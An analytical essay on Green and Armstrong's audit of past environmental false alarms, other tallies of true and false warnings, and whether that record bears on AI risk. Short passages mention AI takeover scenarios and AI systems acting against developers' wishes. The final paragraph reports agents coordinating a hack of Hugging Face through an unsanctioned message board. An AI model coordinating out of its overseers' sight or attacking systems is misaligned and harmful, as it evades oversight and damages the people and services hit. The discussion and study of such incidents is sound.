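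The mad cow disease case mostly supports Green and Armstrong. They cite forecasts of 10 million deaths by 2010 from the human form of the disease, but suspected deaths never exceeded 28 a year. The slaughter of British cattle cannot explain much of that gap, since people had been eating infected beef for about a decade before the alarm of 1996. Green and Armstrong went too far in calling the link to cattle unconfirmed, because laboratory work in 1997 showed that the human and cattle diseases came from the same strain. *Baseless panics and consensus opinions*, written by someone who was in Britain at the time, also fairly points out that people were right to be concerned while nobody knew how many would fall ill, even though the forecasts turned out to be wrong.

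Mercury in fish, Green's main example in the newspaper column, is a mixed case. An EPA employee warned in 2004 that 630,000 American babies a year were at risk because of the mercury in their mothers' blood. Green replied that 74% of Japanese women of childbearing age exceed the same level and that there is no evidence of mental deficiency in Japan. But countries differ in so many ways that this comparison could not reveal a loss of one or two IQ points. Researchers who followed individual children found subtle deficits in the Faroe Islands but mostly none in the Seychelles. Green has a stronger argument that scaring pregnant women away from fish also harms health.

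### How much a few scores matter

Laplace's rule of succession, which Green and Armstrong did not use, illustrates how sensitive their result is. The rule estimates the chance of an outcome from a short record. If *s* of *n* past cases had the outcome, the chance that the next case will have it is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

If none of the 26 forecasts was accurate, the chance that the next alarm is accurate is 1/28, or about 4%. Rescoring lead alone as accurate doubles this to 2/28, about 7%. Rescoring four cases, for example lead, second-hand smoke, CFCs and either asbestos or radon, raises it to 5/28, about 18%. Merging the near-duplicates on the list leaves 22 cases, and if none of those forecasts was accurate, the chance is 1/24, still about 4%.

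The rule assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance makes one more likely to be accurate than another, and that the new alarm belongs to the same pool. Alarms about cheese and the ozone layer do not obviously belong to the same pool, so none of these percentages is a serious estimate for global warming. Even with four corrections, however, 22 of the 26 forecasts would remain inaccurate. The claim that most of these alarms were wrong or exaggerated is much safer than the claim that all of them were, but much less useful for dismissing a new one.

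### Two other tallies

Other researchers have counted true and false warnings and reached very different totals. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner searched for regulatory false positives. They defined these as cases where a government acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. They collected 88 cases that others had described as overreactions, many of them from books critical of environmental regulation, and accepted only four as false positives.

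| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Radon in houses |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in the US, 1976 |

The other three false positives were saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. None of the four is on Green and Armstrong's list. About a dozen of the 88 cases overlap with that list, at least in subject, and Hansen and Tickner rated seven of those as real risks: acid rain, asbestos in schools, DDT, ozone depletion, mercury in fish, radon, and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer. Both pairs cite the same US research programme on acid rain. Green and Armstrong report that it found little environmental damage. Hansen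 and Tickner cite its 1996 assessment, which found most forests unharmed but damage to sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. Both accounts can be true, and whether acid rain was a false alarm depends on how much damage was originally forecast.

Four out of 88 is not the rate at which alarms are false, because the definition is so strict that it excludes even the MMR scare, which was baseless but led no government to restrict the vaccine. "Real risk" is also a low bar, since it requires a hazard and some exposure but not the amount of harm that people had feared. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) had reported the same result earlier. Louis Anthony Cox (not the commenter on Gelman's blog) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that it labelled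 many highly uncertain risks as real, in some cases relying on cautious regulatory assumptions or the mere absence of a known safe dose. His criticism is persuasive, and it mirrors the one that applies to Green and Armstrong, since each team defined its terms so that the outcome it was sceptical of would rarely qualify.

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better selection rule. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book of the same name, he took 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977. Lawless could not have picked cases by how they turned out, because the science on many of them was still unsettled. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. By Laplace's rule, the next warning has a 58% chance of being valid. However, "valid" here means that the threat was real,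 which is a weaker test than whether the warning accurately forecast a catastrophe.

Mazur also looked for early signs that separated the valid warnings from the others. Warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than those that came from government agents or citizen advocacy groups. The amount of news coverage and hype made no difference. Green and Armstrong did not code their cases for origin, so they could not have found such a pattern.

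## What past false alarms can say about AI risk

Green and Armstrong's study does not discuss AI. Writers who dismiss AI risk, the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe or even human extinction, by pointing to past alarms do not appear to use its 26 cases or its scoring either. What they share with it is a form of argument:

1. Most past alarms about technology were false.
2. Concern about AI is another alarm of the same kind.
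3. So concern about AI is probably misplaced.

This argument uses a base rate, the share of cases in a reference class that had a given outcome. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone groups a new case with to estimate how likely that outcome is. Insurers reason this way when they base a young driver's premium on the accidents of other young drivers. But applying the method to AI requires a fair count of past alarms and a good reason to include AI among them.

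### Who makes the argument

James A. Lewis makes this argument most bluntly in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He treats fear of AI as another in a long series of panics, all of them mistaken. His examples include a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine and a pundit's 2019 warning that another pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Lewis replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million.

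That figure includes only deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and some estimates for the whole pandemic exceed 20 million. So the pundit was roughly right, and the pandemic began within a year. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war posed a real existential threat, so at least one of the major technological fears was well founded.

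Grady and Castro set out a more systematic version in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written in 2023 for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank. Their "tech panic cycle" has four stages. At first only specialists know about a new technology, and few people fear it. Then activists raise the alarm, and politicians and journalists spread it. Fear falls as the public starts using the technology, and finally everyone moves on. Their examples are printed books, recorded sound and film. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed novels for murders and suicides, and in 1927 a Heidelberg physician blamed jazz for tooth decay.

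These are reasonable comparisons for generative AI as a creative tool, which was their main subject, because books, records and films also made new content cheap. They are poor comparisons for a catastrophe, because nobody expected the phonograph to cause one. The cycle's four stages also don't allow for an alarm that proves correct, as the one about leaded petrol did after an initial period of trust. Even on jobs, the history is less comforting than Grady and Castro suggest. They call the fear that records would displace musicians unfounded because live shows survived, but thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their jobs when films gained sound.

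Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) are more careful in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. They define a "technopanic" as an intense public, political and academic reaction to a technology, and they write that the label does not mean the technology is harmless. They object to talk of godlike machines, allusions to *The Terminator*, and calls for drastic controls that ignore the costs. They worry that this rhetoric will push politicians into rules that stifle useful innovation. Their concern about policy is fair, but overheated rhetoric is weak evidence that a danger is unreal. In Mazur's 31 controversies, the amount of hype did not help distinguish valid warnings from false ones.

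The fullest recent version is Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He describes seven popular fears that technology would destroy civilisation, and treats AI as the latest. The seven are ever-deadlier weapons after the First World War, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. In his account, intellectuals first describe something that would be fatal if it went far enough. Some of them then use looser assumptions to describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists and journalists drop the caveats, and most people lose interest after 20 or 30 years without an apocalypse. He thinks AI forecasters have made the usual unjustified leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon".

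Landau-Taylor wants people to evaluate each prediction on its merits, and uses the history of false alarms to explain why people readily accept weak arguments for doom. He does not conclude that AI is safe. This is the most defensible use of the record, because it gives readers a reason to examine such arguments closely without deciding in advance whether they are sound.

Some of the failures Landau-Taylor lists are less clear than they look. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europeans. Baldwin exaggerated, but dismissing him as one more alarmist would have been a bigger mistake.

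### Replies, and answers to them

Some past alarms were correct, such as those about deaths from smoking. A critic who mentions overpopulation or global cooling shows only that some alarms are false, which everybody already knew. Someone who looks for failed predictions will find a few whether or not AI is dangerous, so finding them should change nobody's mind. A random sample of past alarms would be much better evidence. Green and Armstrong at least asked other people for cases and published their criteria, which is more than most critics of AI concern have done.

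The same reply applies to a favourite story of people who warn about AI risk. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is no evidence that an AI far more capable than people is possible.

Sceptics can answer that they are pointing to a general tendency and do not mean any single case as proof. They would then have to show that false alarms outnumber ignored dangers. Few have tried, and those who have counted reached very different totals.

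Some of the history is also wrong. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a panel at the DealBook Summit that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. Landau-Taylor found no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War. Victorian doctors worried that train travel drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead wires after one electrocuted a lineman in 1889, but these were fears of local harm.

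Defenders of AI concern add that this time the experts are worried. When the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator, was about to open in 2008, the people who feared it would create a black hole were mostly laypeople, and physicists explained why it was safe. With AI, several of the field's leading researchers are worried. This distinguishes AI from the collider, but not from Green and Armstrong's cases. They included only alarms that scientists had endorsed, such as the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich's warning about overpopulation.

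Another version of the argument is about AI researchers' own record. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose has described a "crying wolf problem" in which companies keep releasing new systems, no catastrophe follows, and people start to discount the warnings. Defenders of the warnings answer that hardly anyone predicted that those particular systems would cause a catastrophe, and that people can ask for rules on a model without forecasting that it will kill anyone. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that smarter-than-human AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a failure before 2043.

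That is true, but a forecast that cannot be proved wrong for 20 years cannot add to anyone's track record in that time. Landau-Taylor similarly complains that careful forecasters of doom speak only of possible scenarios, so they never have to admit a mistake. Green and Armstrong's prediction that the warming alarm would fade has the same weakness because it had no date.

The remaining reply is that AI is different from everything on these lists. Earlier technologies were tools, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI could pursue its own goals and outwit the people trying to stop it. A rejoinder from 2026 is that a defender can answer any precedent a sceptic mentions by imagining a future system so powerful that the comparison fails, and that no observation of present systems can count against an imaginary one.

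In other fields, Armstrong was skeptical of claims that a case was unlike earlier ones. He and colleagues told Congress in 2011, "Nearly everyone believes that their situation is different". *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) recommends demanding evidence for such claims, and gives the example of investors in bubbles, from Dutch tulips to dot-com shares, who believed that past experience no longer applied.

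But sometimes the situation really is different. Lewis himself calls nuclear weapons unique. People concerned about AI can meet Armstrong's demand by naming the difference, explaining why it would change the outcome, and saying what observation would count against it. The claim that AI systems sometimes act against their developers' wishes meets this standard because people can check it on existing systems, unlike the claim that a superintelligence would find a way around any obstacle.

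### Green and Armstrong's steps applied to AI

As with global warming, past alarms could plausibly help forecast whether public fear of AI will fade or governments will regulate AI. They are much less useful for forecasting whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because that depends on what the systems can do and how well people control them.

A bigger obstacle is that Green and Armstrong's list included only alarms that forecast catastrophe through the effects of human activity on the physical environment. Many AI scenarios do not fit, such as an AI seizing power, crippling computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, because the harm would not come from pollution or warming. Complaints about how much water and electricity data centres use come closer to qualifying. Most AI concerns therefore fall outside the original reference class, and the finding that none of the 26 forecasts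 was accurate does not apply to them.

A forecaster can loosen the criterion, but there are several ways to do so, and each produces a different reference class.

| What the cases have in common | Examples | Record |
|---|---|---|
| A new creative medium | Novels, recorded sound, film | Moral fears mostly baseless; some jobs lost |
| A health risk from technology | Mazur's 31 controversies | 18 warnings valid |
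| A forecast that technology will destroy civilisation | The seven earlier fears in Palladium | None has come true, but governments acted on several |
| A weapon of mass destruction | Nuclear weapons | A real danger; no nuclear attack since 1945 |
| A more capable group meets a less capable one | Humans and other apes; European colonists and indigenous peoples | Usually bad for the less capable side |

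Applying Laplace's rule to the seven forecasts of civilisation's end gives the next such forecast an 11% chance of coming true, compared with 58% for a warning like Mazur's. None of these reference classes is obviously right for AI. Film is a poor match because a film cannot do anything by itself. Colonisation is also a poor match, since people design and train AI systems, whereas indigenous peoples had no say in what the colonists were like.

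The version of structured analogies that Green and Armstrong tested bases each expert's forecast on the case that the expert rates most similar. With AI, this would only shift the experts' disagreement to the similarity ratings. An expert who rates film 8 and nuclear weapons 3 would get a forecast that the fear will fade, while one who reverses those ratings would get a forecast of a lasting danger that governments have to manage. Green and Armstrong designed the method to bring out knowledge that experts had overlooked, but here it would mostly reproduce the opinions they already held.

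### The missing record of extinctions

If a forecast of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be left to record it. Any list of past extinction forecasts will therefore contain only failures, no matter how often such forecasts are right. Green and Armstrong's cases mostly avoid this problem, because some people would have survived a famine or a wave of cancer and recorded it.

Suppose people have made *n* forecasts of extinction, each with an independent chance *p* of coming true. Given that somebody is alive to count them, the chance that all of them failed is 1, whatever the value of *p*, so humanity's survival cannot favour one value of *p* over another. If we ignored that condition, the chance that all of them fail would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. With seven forecasts and *p* = 0.5, that is 1 in 128, so survival would seem to be strong evidence that *p* is small.

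Philosophers disagree about which calculation to use. In a well-known thought experiment, a prisoner faces a large firing squad and finds himself alive after the shots. Although he could not have observed his own death, he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that the dangers it has faced were small. Even then, it is evidence only about those dangers. We can learn very little about AI from the fact that nuclear fallout did not kill everyone, because the two would do harm in completely different ways.

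### What a low base rate leaves open

Even if the base rate is low, a precaution may be worth its cost. In the simplest calculation, a precaution is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *r* is the share of the danger that the precaution removes, *L* is the loss if the disaster happens, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. Take *p* as 4%, roughly what Laplace's rule gives for no accurate forecasts out of 26, and suppose that a precaution removes a quarter of the danger. The left side is then 1% of the loss. If the loss is eight billion lives, the precaution saves 80 million lives on average. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings, although most fire alarms are false, because leaving is cheap and burning to death is not.

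The formula does not always favour precaution. A rule may remove none of the danger if developers move to another country. The benefits people would give up, such as new medicines, also count against a rule, and Lewis expects AI rules to stifle economies and hurt poorer people most. When the possible loss is enormous, even a tiny and poorly supported probability can seem to justify any precaution, so the calculation is least trustworthy when *p* is little more than a guess.

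Armstrong rejected precautionary arguments about climate, which hold that governments need not wait for full proof before they act against a serious danger. He and his colleagues call the precautionary principle "anti-scientific" and say it is meant to silence people who disagree. They compare the case for climate regulation to a three-legged stool because it needs scientific forecasts that temperatures will rise, that the net effects will be seriously harmful, and that the proposed rules will do more good than the alternatives. A case for regulating AI would similarly need forecasts that very capable systems are coming, that they will be dangerous, and that a particular rule will help.

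Asking for all three forecasts is sensible, and proposals for AI rules are often weakest in showing that the rule would help. But Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if any of the forecasts is missing, there is no scientific basis for regulation. That makes doing nothing the default, even though doing nothing also depends on a forecast that nothing terrible will happen in the meantime.

### Conservative forecasting and AI progress

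The forecast that very capable systems are coming is the easiest of the three to check. Armstrong advises forecasting conservatively in uncertain situations, which for a trend usually means damping it, or assuming that it will weaken. Armstrong and colleagues found 150 experimental comparisons that bore on their guidelines, and all of them supported the guidelines. But they say that a no-change forecast is not conservative when existing knowledge points to change, and that damping can be wrong for a consistent long-term trend with well-supported causes. Their example is Moore's Law, which they describe as a doubling of computer performance roughly every two years.

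Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared AI forecasts with the outcomes of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
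|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
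| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not large yet | Not large yet |

Todd's explanation of his own errors is directly relevant to Armstrong's advice. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the earlier rate, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. This damping made his forecasts too slow. He had also misread the scale of the tests. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

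Armstrong's defenders could say that AI progress is an exception, like Moore's Law. But that was harder to see in early 2025, when the faster trend was only about a year old and Todd was forecasting almost two years ahead. Another of Armstrong and colleagues' guidelines is to be conservative when forecasting further ahead than the data go back. A forecaster who had treated the faster trend as a new series and followed that guideline would have made the same mistake as Todd, or a worse one.

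Eighteen months of unusually fast progress do not refute such a well-supported rule, and the cautious forecasts about GDP and employment were right. But the results weaken one common reason for dismissing AI risk, the belief that the technology is mostly hype.

Past false alarms are not evidence that AI will do harm. In the population alarm, Ehrlich was right that the world's population would keep growing, and it has more than doubled since 1968, but the famines he expected did not follow. AI could likewise become far more capable without causing a catastrophe, so a forecast of harm needs its own evidence about how AI systems use their abilities and whether people can control them.

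Green began the abstract of his 2011 manuscript by contrasting a beach patrol that has sighted a shark with someone who predicts a catastrophe 100 years from now. People concerned about AI once relied almost entirely on prediction, but they now also cite observed incidents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined one for the evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, and about 700 agents joined the attack by Redwood Research's count. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but it is direct evidence, which no list of past alarms could have provided, that AI agents can do harm their developers did not intend.
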